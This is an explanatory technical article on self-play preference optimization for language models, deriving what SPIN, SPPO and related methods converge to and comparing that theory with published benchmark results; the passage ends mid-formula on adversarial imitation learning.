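# Self-play preference optimization for language models: what each method converges to

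## What is self-play training, and what is its target?

Self-play training is a family of methods that improve a language model using text it has written itself. The model answers a set of prompts, an update makes the answers that are better by some standard more probable, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. The best-known versions are self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), self-play preference optimization (SPPO) and Nash learning from human feedback, all from 2023 and 2024. They share most of their mathematics and differ mainly in the standard, which determines the method's target. The target is the distribution of answers that further updates would leave unchanged, though a given training run may not reach it.

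Self-play training is older than language models. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a program on games against itself, and it went from random play to superhuman chess within 24 hours. The rules of chess determined who won each game. Self-play with a language model needs another way to judge the outcome, because no set of rules determines which of two answers to a question is better.

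### Policies, demonstrations and preferences

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x). In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, which gives each prompt a probability distribution over complete responses. Training a policy only shifts probability from some responses to others.

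Preference training typically begins with supervised fine-tuning, as Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe in their survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*. Developers collect example responses, called demonstrations, and train the model π to give them high probability. The loss is the average of −log π(y|x) over prompts x and demonstrations y. It is lowest when π equals p_data, the distribution the demonstrations came from.

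The reason lies in a quantity that returns in every later formula, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = E_{y∼p}[ log( p(y) / q(y) ) ]

Here E_{y∼p} means the average over responses drawn from p. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q can change its value. The supervised loss equals KL(p_data‖π) plus a constant that does not depend on the model, so minimising one minimises the other. Supervised fine-tuning therefore has its own target, p_data, which in the ideal case it would reach without self-play.

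Methods that infer a goal from demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Comparisons are easier to give, and the person comparing need not be able to write a near-optimal answer. A pairwise preference consists of a prompt x, a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l. A preference model P generalises from such data to any two responses y and y', returning P(y ≻ y'|x), the probability that y beats y' on prompt x.

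The most common way to build one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which assigns each response a single score r(x,y), usually called its reward, and converts score differences into probabilities:

P(y ≻ y'|x) = σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y') ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88% (own calculation). Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt does not change any probability. Much of what follows depends on this property. Because each response has one score, the model puts the responses in a single order and cannot represent a loop in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, cite psychological work going back to 1969 in which human choices formed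 such loops. With loops there may be no best response, so SPPO and the Nash methods aim instead for a Nash equilibrium, a policy whose win rate is at least one half against every other policy.

### Reward minus a penalty

Given a reward, the obvious course is to maximise it. A learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, however, and a policy that chases it without restraint may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the supervised starting point. For each prompt, one looks for the policy π that maximises

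E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖μ)

where β > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

π_new(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The new policy is proportional to the old policy times exp(reward / penalty weight).

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves this by substituting π_new into the objective and rearranging it into −β KL(π‖π_new) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π = π_new, so the solution is unique. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula through statistical physics, control theory and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and remarks that the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

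For example (own calculation), suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The common one has probability 0.9 under the reference policy and earns a reward of 0, while the rare one has probability 0.1 and earns a reward of 1. The formula raises the rare response's probability to 0.23 with β = 1, to 0.45 with β = 0.5, and to 0.86 with β = 0.25. If its starting probability were zero, it would stay at zero whatever the reward, because the formula only multiplies the starting probability.

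Repeating the step with the same reward and the reference frozen at μ gives 0.23 in every round. If each round instead uses the latest policy as its reference, the exponents add up. After t rounds the policy is proportional to μ exp(t·r/β), which is what one round with penalty β/t would have produced. At β = 1, the probability of the rare response rises from 0.23 after the first round to 0.45 after the second, 0.86 after the fourth and above 0.999 after the tenth. A self-play method that penalizes distance from a frozen reference therefore has as its target a compromise between that reference and the reward, while one that penalizes distance from its previous version has the highest-scoring response as its target, even if the update, reward and β are the same.

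### From the formula to a loss on pairs

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since it is a sum over all possible responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoids the sum by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π_new(y|x) / μ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

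The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only score differences, so the term cancels when two responses meet:

P(y_w ≻ y_l|x) = σ( β log( π_new(y_w|x) / μ(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_new(y_l|x) / μ(y_l|x) ) )

DPO substitutes the model being trained for π_new and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over a dataset of preference pairs. Each step raises the probability of winners relative to losers, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. DPO does no sampling during training. It also needs no separate reward model, because the policy itself encodes a reward equal to β times its log-ratio to the reference.

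The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Wu and colleagues note that this gap can widen because the losing response's probability falls, while the winning response's probability hardly changes.

### The common loop and its three judges

DPO in its original form makes a single pass over a fixed dataset, whereas self-play repeats training in a loop. In each round, the current policy π_t samples responses to a set of prompts, labels mark which responses are better, and training on the labelled responses produces π_{t+1}, which does the sampling in the next round. The prompts can stay the same throughout, while the responses are new each time. New judgement about which responses are better comes only from the labels, which can have three sources.

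SPIN, introduced by Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, pairs each demonstration with the current model's answer to the same prompt and always counts the demonstration as the winner. It trains on these pairs with a loss that has the same form as DPO's, using the previous round's model as the reference. Because no judge compares the two answers, the generated one counts as the loser even if most readers would have preferred it.

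SPPO leaves the decision to a frozen preference model. Wu and colleagues used PairRM, a small model of 0.4 billion parameters, to compare the policy's answers with one another. Their idealised update is the closed-form solution once more, with a win rate in the place of the reward:

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t|x) )

Here ∝ means "proportional to", P(y ≻ π_t|x) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from the current policy, and the step size η takes the place of 1/β. The reward changes each round because the opponent policy changes, even though the preference model stays fixed. The calculation above assumed a fixed reward, so it does not apply here, and finding the target requires game theory.

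The label can also come from the model being trained. In Self-Rewarding Language Models (Yuan et al., 2024), the model grades its own responses and is then trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. Each update to the policy also changes the judge, so the target can move.

### Four things that "converges" can mean

In papers on self-play, the claim that a method converges, or reaches its optimum, can have several meanings that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a fixed point exists, which is a policy that the update leaves unchanged. Knowing that one exists is little help in predicting where a run will go. In the two-response example with a moving reference, the policy that always gives the better response is a fixed point. The policy that always gives the worse one is also a fixed point, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero, but no run that starts with probabilities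 of 0.9 and 0.1 will ever end there.

Convergence means that the sequence of policies, from some range of starting points, approaches the fixed point. A fixed point can exist without convergence, as a game like rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose there are three answers, where A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. Under the policy that gives each a probability of one third, every answer has a win rate of one half, so the SPPO update multiplies all three probabilities by the same factor and the policy stays the same. If the policy starts with slightly too much A, C gains, which then favours B, which then favours A. According to *Multiplicative weights, equalizers, and P=PPAD* (2016), the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors may "repel" such multiplicative updates. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) studies a version with random sampling and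 finds that actual play in such games concentrates on deterministic choices, which are about as far from one third each as a policy can get.

Such a sequence can still succeed on average. The average iterate is an equal mixture of all the policies the run produced, so a saved model chosen at random answers each prompt. The last iterate is the final model. In the rock-paper-scissors case, the swings towards A, C and B can cancel out in the mixture even though each policy remains lopsided. Regret is the amount by which a player's choices fell short of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) restates the general result that if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average iterates approach an equilibrium at the rate of regret divided by T. The duality gap, which is how much the best opponent could still gain, measures the distance from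 equilibrium.

SPPO's guarantee covers the average of its iterates, not the last one. This matters in practice because developers normally release the last checkpoint of a language model, and keeping every checkpoint and drawing one for each answer is costly. Even last-iterate convergence does not guarantee a usable speed. *Optimistic* multiplicative weights, a refinement of the same update, converges in its last iterate in two-player zero-sum games, but *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reports a lower bound under which this convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

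The remaining sense of convergence is empirical. Experimenters conclude that a training run has converged when its benchmark scores stop improving. Chen and colleagues found that the gains from successive rounds of SPIN shrank towards zero, and took this to suggest that the model had reached a limiting point. They may be right, but scores would also flatten if the benchmark could not measure further changes, if the optimiser had stalled, or if the model could not represent the target.

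### What the proofs take for granted

The theorems about these methods rest on two assumptions that no real run satisfies. The first is that the policy class, the set of distributions the network can express with some setting of its weights, contains the distributions the proofs require. Chen and colleagues assume that some setting reproduces p_data exactly, and Wu and colleagues assume that some setting reproduces each of their updates. This assumption is needed because the closed-form solution is derived by optimizing over all probability distributions. A network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so it can express only a small fraction of those distributions, and π_new may not be one of them.

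Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, use a toy model to show what can go wrong outside the slice. Three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making the first response more likely makes the second less likely. Training starts from θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. If most comparisons in the dataset are between the first and third responses, DPO increases θ because the first has the higher reward. The second response, which is the best, then becomes the least likely. At θ = 0.1 the probabilities are 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, and the mean reward has dropped from 2 to 1.97 (own calculation). This happens even with unlimited, perfectly labelled data. Fitting a reward model first and then maximising its penalised reward would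 not have lowered the mean reward, which suggests that the problem comes from DPO's shortcut of fitting the policy directly to the comparisons when the policy class is too small.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) explains why a nearly adequate policy class needs a further condition to guarantee a nearly correct answer. The policy that fits the preferences best may not be the one closest to the ideal policy, and if the objective is flat, several quite different policies may fit about equally well. Large language models are far more flexible than the one-parameter policy in the toy case, so that case shows that such an error is possible, but not how large it is in practice.

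The theorems also assume exact minimisation, meaning that π_{t+1} is the global minimum of a loss averaged over every prompt and every response the current policy could give. In practice, each round samples a handful of responses per prompt and takes a limited number of gradient steps. The sampled loss does not directly constrain unsampled responses, whose probabilities change only as a side effect of training on the sampled ones. The imperfect π_{t+1} then becomes the next round's reference and source of responses, so errors can accumulate across rounds, and a bound on the error of one update does not by itself bound the error of the final model.

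## Where does self-play against demonstrations converge in theory?

In theory SPIN converges to p_data, the demonstration distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that the SPIN update leaves p_data unchanged, and they derive a formula for the update when training minimises the loss exactly. They do not derive how fast the policies approach p_data or which settings make them converge, but both follow from the formula with a little algebra and depend on λ, SPIN's regularisation strength. Exact updates converge from any starting point only if λ is above 1/2. Chen and colleagues mostly trained with λ = 0.1, so the formula alone cannot explain their runs.

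### From a two-player game to one loss

SPIN starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations. Chen and colleagues describe each round as a game between two players. The opponent is the current policy π_t, which writes a response y' to each prompt. The main player is a scoring function f(x,y), which should give demonstrations higher scores than the opponent's responses. The simplest objective for f is to maximise the average difference

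E[ f(x,y) − f(x,y') ]

where y comes from p_data and y' from π_t. This has no maximum, because doubling an f that achieves a positive difference doubles the difference. Chen and colleagues therefore pass the difference through a decreasing convex function ℓ and minimise

E[ ℓ( f(x,y) − f(x,y') ) ], with ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t))

This choice of ℓ is the logistic loss, −log σ(t), which DPO also uses. It falls from 0.69 at a score difference of zero to 0.13 at two and 0.02 at four, so pushing the scores further apart reduces the loss only slightly.

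Next comes the opponent's turn. Its new version should write responses that score highly under the trained function f_{t+1}, without moving too far from π_t. It maximises

E_{y∼π}[ f_{t+1}(x,y) ] − λ KL(π‖π_t)

This is the reward-minus-penalty problem of the previous section with f_{t+1} as the reward, so its solution is proportional to π_t exp(f_{t+1}/λ).

So far the procedure needs a scorer and a generator, as a generative adversarial network does. Chen and colleagues make do with one model by considering only scoring functions of the form

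f(x,y) = λ log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) )

where π is the same language model with other weights. Training the scorer now means training π, and the result is f_{t+1} = λ log(π_{t+1}/π_t). Substituting this into the opponent's solution gives π_t × (π_{t+1}/π_t), which is π_{t+1}. The model that best separates demonstrations from the old responses is already the next opponent, and no second optimisation is necessary. If the policy class contains every distribution, the restriction on f costs nothing, because every scoring function corresponds to some policy's log-ratio, as in DPO.

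The whole round therefore reduces to minimising one loss over π:

L(π; π_t) = E[ ℓ( λ log( π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ) − λ log( π(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x) ) ) ]

The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same loss with β in place of λ and describes the outcome as a "demonstration-level policy".

The score in this loss measures how much a response's probability has changed since the last round. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a response can therefore have a higher score than another while being less probable. Suppose a demonstration rises from 0.001 to 0.002 while a generated response falls from 0.10 to 0.09. The demonstration has the higher score, but the model is still 45 times more likely to produce the generated response. In the paper's experiments, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations fell below that of the generated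 responses as the rounds went on. This is a problem if the model is expected to start reproducing its demonstrations, but it does not contradict convergence to p_data, because matching a distribution does not require each demonstration to be more probable than whichever response the model happened to write.

### What "if and only if" covers

Chen and colleagues summarise their main result, Theorem 5.2, by saying that optimisation stops if and only if the policy equals p_data. The theorem assumes that the policy class contains p_data and that the loss ℓ is convex and non-increasing, with a negative slope at zero. The logistic, hinge, exponential and linear (1 − t) losses all meet the conditions on ℓ.

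The "if" half is the stronger one. When π_t equals p_data, π_t is a global minimum of L(π; π_t) for every λ. The demonstration and the generated response are then independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them does not change the average loss. Each pair's loss ℓ(t) can therefore be replaced by the average of ℓ(t) and ℓ(−t), which is at least ℓ(0) because ℓ is convex. The policy π_t attains ℓ(0) because its log-ratios to itself are all zero.

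For the "only if" half, suppose π_t differs from p_data. Chen and colleagues compute the loss of jumping straight to p_data and treat it as a function g(λ). At λ = 0 it equals ℓ(0), the loss of staying put. Its slope there is

g'(0) = ℓ'(0) [ KL(p_data‖π_t) + KL(π_t‖p_data) ]

which is negative, since ℓ slopes downwards at zero and both divergences are positive. So there is a threshold λ₀ such that p_data has a lower loss than π_t whenever λ is between zero and λ₀. The threshold depends on π_t, and the theorem does not provide one λ that works for every policy.

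A prompt with two possible responses illustrates the threshold. Suppose p_data gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the model starts at 0.5 and 0.5. With the logistic loss, p_data has a lower loss than the starting policy only when λ is below about 2.37 (own calculation). At λ = 5, the loss is 1.04 at p_data and 0.69 at the starting policy. The model would still move toward p_data, because a shorter move in that direction lowers the loss.

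That holds in general, and the condition on λ can be dropped under the stronger assumption that the policy class contains both p_data and the intermediate policies π_ε, proportional to π_t^(1−ε) p_data^ε (own calculation). The log-ratios of π_ε to π_t are ε times those of p_data, apart from a constant that cancels, so the loss of π_ε is exactly g(λε). For any positive λ, a small enough ε brings λε below λ₀, so π_t is not a minimum.

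The theorem identifies a stopping point. It does not compare π_{t+1} with p_data, so if the policy is not yet at that point, the next update could make it worse.

### The exact update

Theorem 5.4 gives the next policy explicitly, though only for the logistic loss. If training finds the global minimum, and the policy class contains the policy on the right-hand side, then

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) ( p_data(y|x) / π_t(y|x) )^(1/λ)

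To see why, take any two responses u and v to the same prompt. The pair with u as the demonstration and v as the generated response occurs with probability a = p_data(u) π_t(v), and the reverse pair with probability b = p_data(v) π_t(u). With s = f(u) − f(v), the two cases contribute a ℓ(s) + b ℓ(−s) to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives s = log(a/b). The scoring function f = log(p_data/π_t), plus any term that depends only on the prompt, satisfies this for every pair. Setting f equal to λ log(π_{t+1}/π_t) and solving for π_{t+1} gives the formula.

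The best score is thus the same for every λ, but with a smaller λ the policy has to move further to express it. Chen and colleagues read the formula the same way and conclude that raising λ as the model approaches p_data makes training more stable.

The proof also shows that the lowest loss a round can reach is log 2 minus a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. Here it measures how easily one can tell which response in a pair is the demonstration. In the two-response example, this minimum rises from 0.60 in the first round to log 2, about 0.69, once the model matches p_data (own calculation). A training loss that falls further in later rounds than in earlier ones would therefore not show that the model is getting closer to p_data.

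The formula also implies that SPIN can directly raise the probability of a response the model would not produce in a million samples, because demonstrations enter the loss whether or not the model would have written them. SPPO compares only the model's own samples, so it cannot do this until the model generates such a response.

### Which values of λ lead to p_data

Taking logarithms in the formula turns the update into a simple recursion (own calculation). For two responses u and v, define the gap in log-odds as

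D_t = log( π_t(u)/π_t(v) ) − log( p_data(u)/p_data(v) )

It is zero for every pair exactly when π_t equals p_data. The normalising constant cancels in the ratio π_{t+1}(u)/π_{t+1}(v), which leaves

D_{t+1} = (1 − 1/λ) D_t

Each exact round multiplies the gap by 1 − 1/λ, for every prompt and every pair of responses. The gap shrinks when this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be greater than 1/2. At λ = 1 the factor is zero, so the gap closes in a single round. When λ is above 1, the gap shrinks without changing sign, more slowly the larger λ is. When λ is between 1/2 and 1, the model overshoots in each round, but by less each time. At exactly 1/2 it alternates between two policies forever, and below 1/2 the overshoot grows with each round.

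For the two-response example, this is the probability of the first response, which starts at 0.5 and should end at 0.8 (own calculation):

| λ | Factor per round | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.569 | 0.622 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.771 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.910 | 0.684 | 0.858 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.941 |
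| 0.1 | −9 | above 0.999999 | below 10^(−48) | practically 1 |

At λ = 0.1, the first round raises the ratio of the two probabilities from 1 to 4^10, about a million, while the ratio under p_data is 4. The second round overshoots in the other direction, by nine times as much on a log scale. By Theorem 5.2, p_data is a fixed point for λ = 0.1, but exact updates move away from it unless they start there.

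Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, prove a rate for part of this range. For λ of at least 1, they show that exact SPIN updates satisfy

KL(p_data‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − 1/λ) KL(p_data‖π_t)

so the divergence vanishes geometrically, and it does so for the last iterate. The bound is cautious. At λ = 2 it promises that the divergence will at least halve in each round, while in the example it falls from 0.193 to 0.044 and then to 0.010 (own calculation). Their proof needs the normalising constant of the update to be at most one, which holds for λ ≥ 1 and fails below it, so the lemma does not cover λ = 0.1.

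Li and colleagues also prove a more general theorem about a game between a policy and a scoring function, in which the duality gap after K rounds is at most of order 1/√K. This result applies to the average of the policies, and they leave last-iterate convergence in this setting open. The theorem replaces the logistic loss with a linear one, requires scores to stay within a fixed limit, and adds a penalty that keeps each scoring function close to the previous one. SPIN imposes neither the limit nor the penalty.

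### How firmly the loss holds a model at the target

Some later work disputes that SPIN would stay at p_data even if it got there. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that when the generated response becomes the same as the demonstration, the two log-ratios in the loss cancel. The loss is then ℓ(0) for every policy, so every policy is optimal. They blame this for SPIN's instability, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* repeats the argument.

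The argument is weaker than it seems for the logistic loss, because two identical distributions do not produce identical draws. If both give two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a demonstration and a generated response differ 32% of the time. These pairs are enough to make p_data the only minimum, because the logistic loss is strictly convex. The argument does hold for a linear ℓ, where the contributions of the two responses cancel on average, and when p_data puts all its probability on one response. The second case is more realistic than it looks, since a fine-tuning dataset often has only one demonstration per prompt, and a model that had memorised it would repeat it word for word.

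With a small λ, the loss still has a minimum at p_data, but it is so shallow that the randomness of sampled responses could easily hide it. Suppose the model has reached p_data = (0.8, 0.2) and drifts to (0.9, 0.1) during the next round. The expected loss rises by about 0.0003 at λ = 0.1 and by 0.43 at λ = 5 (own calculation).

The two remedies lead to different endpoints. SPACE keeps the previous policy as its reference but classifies each response separately as real or generated, instead of comparing the two. Wang and colleagues prove that the SPACE loss reaches its minimum at p_data and that the procedure converges stably to it. T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, drops the reference policy and scores a response by α log π(y|x), where α is a positive constant. It also compares the current model's response with one from the initial model, so that the loss still provides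 a training signal when the signal from the first comparison weakens.

However, removing the reference moves the fixed point (own calculation). Under the logistic loss and without the second comparison, the exact T-SPIN update is proportional to (p_data/π_t)^(1/α), and its fixed point is proportional to p_data^(1/(1+α)), a flattened version of p_data. In the two-response example with α = 1, the fixed point is (0.667, 0.333), and restoring the second comparison does not change it. Exact minimisation of the T-SPIN loss would therefore not, in general, stop at the demonstration distribution, although T-SPIN may still train better models than SPIN.

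### Why training at λ = 0.1 need not swing

Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for the first three rounds and to 5.0 for the fourth and last, because they considered the model close to convergence by then. Exact updates would have multiplied the gap by −9 in each of the first three rounds and by 0.8 in the fourth. The model's benchmark scores instead rose in every round, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that swings between extremes.

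The likely reason is that no round came near the exact minimum. Training begins at π_t and moves gradually towards the minimum, which at λ = 0.1 lies ten times as far away as p_data in log-odds, in the same direction. A run that stops early can end up near p_data simply because p_data is on the way. If a round covers only a fraction s of the full move, the recursion becomes

D_{t+1} = (1 − s/λ) D_t

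and the gap shrinks as long as s is less than 2λ (own calculation). At λ = 0.1 a round that covers 5% of the distance halves the gap, 10% closes it, and anything above 20% makes it grow.

In the two-response example, gradient descent with the log-odds as the only parameter and a learning rate of 1 takes the model past p_data after about 98 steps. The model reaches a probability of 0.99 after about 385 steps and covers 90% of the distance to the minimum after about 2,500 (own calculation). Nothing in the loss marks the point where the model passes p_data, and the gradient there is still 88% as strong as at the start, so where such a model ends up depends on the number and size of the steps.

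Chen and colleagues used few training steps and a small learning rate. They trained for two epochs per round in batches of 64, on 50,000 generated responses in the first round and 100,000 in each later one, or about 1,560 steps and then 3,125. The peak learning rate was 5 × 10^(−7) in the first two rounds and 10^(−7) in the last two. These settings make a partial move plausible but don't prove it, because a network with seven billion weights can change its output probabilities a good deal through tiny changes to each weight. The fraction s will also vary from prompt to prompt.

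With finite data, the exact minimum may not exist. The formula assumes that every response can appear either as a demonstration or as generated text. In practice, each prompt comes with one demonstration and one generated response, which almost always differ, and a sufficiently flexible model can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between their log-ratios without limit. When Li and colleagues ran SPIN with its recommended settings, the gradient norm started near 10^4 and fell to around 10^(−4). This would be expected if the model had learned to separate nearly all the pairs, because the logistic loss is then almost flat.

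This also suggests a practical role for the larger λ in the last round, which should make that round change the policy much less than the earlier ones did. Each pair's gradient weight contains the factor σ(−λd), where d is the difference between the two log-ratios. Once d reaches 2, this factor is 0.45 at λ = 0.1 but only 0.00005 at λ = 5 (own calculation), so at λ = 5, pairs that the model has moved apart even slightly contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

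The published procedure also departs from the theory in its training data. From the second round on, Chen and colleagues trained on the previous round's generated responses together with the new ones. If π_t remains the reference for all pairs, the exact update divides p_data by the average of π_t and π_{t−1} instead of by π_t alone. At λ = 1, the model in the example would reach 0.8 in the first round, move to 0.896 in the second, and then approach 0.8 in shrinking oscillations (own calculation). The distribution p_data is still a fixed point, but the model stays there only once two successive policies have matched it.

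## Does self-play against demonstrations reach its target in practice?

Experiments show that SPIN can raise benchmark scores, but not that it brings a model to p_data, and one measurement suggests that it can move a model away from p_data. The score gains are puzzling because supervised fine-tuning has the same ideal endpoint as SPIN. Chen and colleagues started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Training it again this way on the same dataset lowered its average score, while SPIN raised it by five points.

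### The original experiment

Chen and colleagues started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the open model Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned with one pass through UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. They sampled 50,000 prompts from the same set, used only the first exchange of each dialogue, and ran four rounds of SPIN. They evaluated each model on six benchmarks, including GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The column for the other four benchmarks was calculated for this report.

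| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Other four, mean | All six, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.76 | 43.73 | 69.59 | 58.14 |
| One more supervised epoch | 25.85 | 44.39 | 68.28 | 57.23 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 70.13 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 70.45 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 71.22 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 71.28 | 63.16 |
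| DPO from the starting model | 33.43 | 55.19 | 69.81 | 61.31 |

The DPO model in the last row was trained on about 62,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4. SPIN overtook it in the second round without using any preference data. On MT-Bench, which scores chat answers out of ten, SPIN raised the starting model's score from 5.94 to 6.78 in three rounds.

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for 78% of SPIN's total gain on the six benchmarks (own calculation), and the GSM8K gain may not reflect new ability. In their tests of SPACE, Wang and colleagues measured 37.68 on GSM8K for Mistral-7B before any fine-tuning on dialogues. The two groups' evaluations may differ in detail, but the comparison suggests that Hugging Face's fine-tuning had lowered the model's score by about ten points and that SPIN recovered most of the loss.

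Chen and colleagues report that UltraChat's dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo APIs, although they also describe the demonstrations as human-annotated. The p_data in this experiment is therefore the output distribution of a stronger language model, and the result is closer to distillation than to a model improving itself from human examples.

### Why SPIN can differ from more supervised training

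At the start of a round, SPIN and supervised training push the model in the same direction on average (own calculation). The SPIN gradient has one term that raises the log-probability of the demonstration and another that lowers the log-probability of the generated response. Before the first step, the model is still π_t, which generated the responses. The gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, because its probabilities sum to one. The second term therefore adds only noise, and the average SPIN gradient is λ/2 times the supervised gradient.

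The two methods part ways once the model has moved. As long as λ times the log-ratios stays small, SPIN approximately follows the gradient of

(λ/2) [ KL(p_data‖π) − KL(π_t‖π) ]

Lowering this quantity moves the model towards the demonstrations and away from its previous version. Supervised training uses only the first term, which has less effect as the model approaches p_data. The second term continues to have an effect, which may be why SPIN can still change a model after supervised training has little left to add. The second term can also move the model past p_data.

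This would explain why the age of the generated responses matters. When Chen and colleagues kept training on the first round's responses for extra epochs, the score levelled off below what a second round with new responses achieved. Wang and colleagues found the same with SPACE. But a new round also replaces the reference policy, so neither experiment isolates the effect of the new responses.

The claim that supervised training had stalled is less certain than it appears from the table. In their tests of T-SPIN, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same checkpoint further on the same 200,000 dialogues. GSM8K rose from 25.85 to 42.25, where Chen and colleagues had seen a slight fall, and the average over ten benchmarks rose from 38.56 to 42.01. SPIN, trained on 50,000 of the demonstrations, peaked at an average of 41.14, half a point above the 40.65 that supervised training reached with the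 same number. Both studies used the same starting model and dataset, so the disagreement probably comes from the training recipe or the evaluation. Because the supervised baseline varies this much between studies, it is weak support for the claim that self-play extracts something supervised training cannot.

### Had the model reached a limit?

The average gain per round fell from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and finally 0.19. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model had reached a limiting point. Part of the slowdown came from their training settings. They cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised λ fiftyfold for the last one, both of which limit how far the model moves. But the gain had already halved in the second round, when these settings were unchanged and the training set was twice as large. Returns were therefore diminishing even before the settings changed,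 though this does not show that the limit is p_data.

Training with DPO after the fourth round raised the average further. Chen and colleagues report 64.05, a gain of 0.89, but the six scores they list average 64.74 (own calculation), so at least one printed figure is wrong. Either figure shows that the network could still improve in ways measurable on these benchmarks. The demonstrations may have set the limit on self-play, or the optimiser may have been taking very small steps by the fourth round.

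The average log-probability of the demonstrations, unlike benchmark scores, tracks a model's distance from p_data, because its negative is the supervised loss, which equals KL(p_data‖π) plus a constant. In their work on SPACE, Wang and colleagues tracked SPIN's implicit reward, which reflects the change in a response's log-probability since the round began. During the first round of a SPIN run, this reward fell for the demonstrations and fell faster for the generated responses. The gap between them widened, as the loss requires, but the demonstrations became less probable. The estimate of KL(p_data‖π) on those demonstrations was therefore rising, which means the model was moving away from its supposed target.

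This result comes from one round of one run, and Chen and colleagues did not report the same quantity for theirs. Their sample answers suggest that the model moved only part of the way towards the demonstrations. One prompt was about how the economic growth of the English town of Horsham compared with that of its neighbours. The starting model answered that Horsham was growing "significantly" faster. In the demonstration, the writer says they have no access to the latest data and recommends official statistics. After three rounds, the model's answer also began with a disclaimer about lacking recent data, but it went on to give growth forecasts to a tenth of a percentage point and attributed them to a 2019 report.

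A model at a stable fixed point should also stay there if training continues. When Wang and colleagues reran SPIN for five rounds in each of their two papers, the average score peaked in the third round and then fell, from 49.33 to 48.57 starting from Mistral-7B and from 41.14 to 40.62 starting from the Zephyr checkpoint. These drops are small, and the tables give no spread across repeated runs. But the model trained from Zephyr was still changing more than its average shows, because gains and losses on individual tests partly cancelled. Between the third and fifth rounds, its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 14.46 to 22.88, while its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 57.74 to 53.59. Chen and colleagues stopped after four rounds, and their gentler settings at the end may have kept their model from drifting similarly.

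### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Li and colleagues place SPIN in a family of methods from robotics called adversarial imitation learning. In these methods, a reward function learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the learner's, while the learner tries to earn a high reward. Supervised fine-tuning corresponds to the older alternative, behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. With p_data as the expert, the game is

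max over r, min over π of E_{y∼p_data}[ r(x,y) ] − E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) ] − ψ(r)

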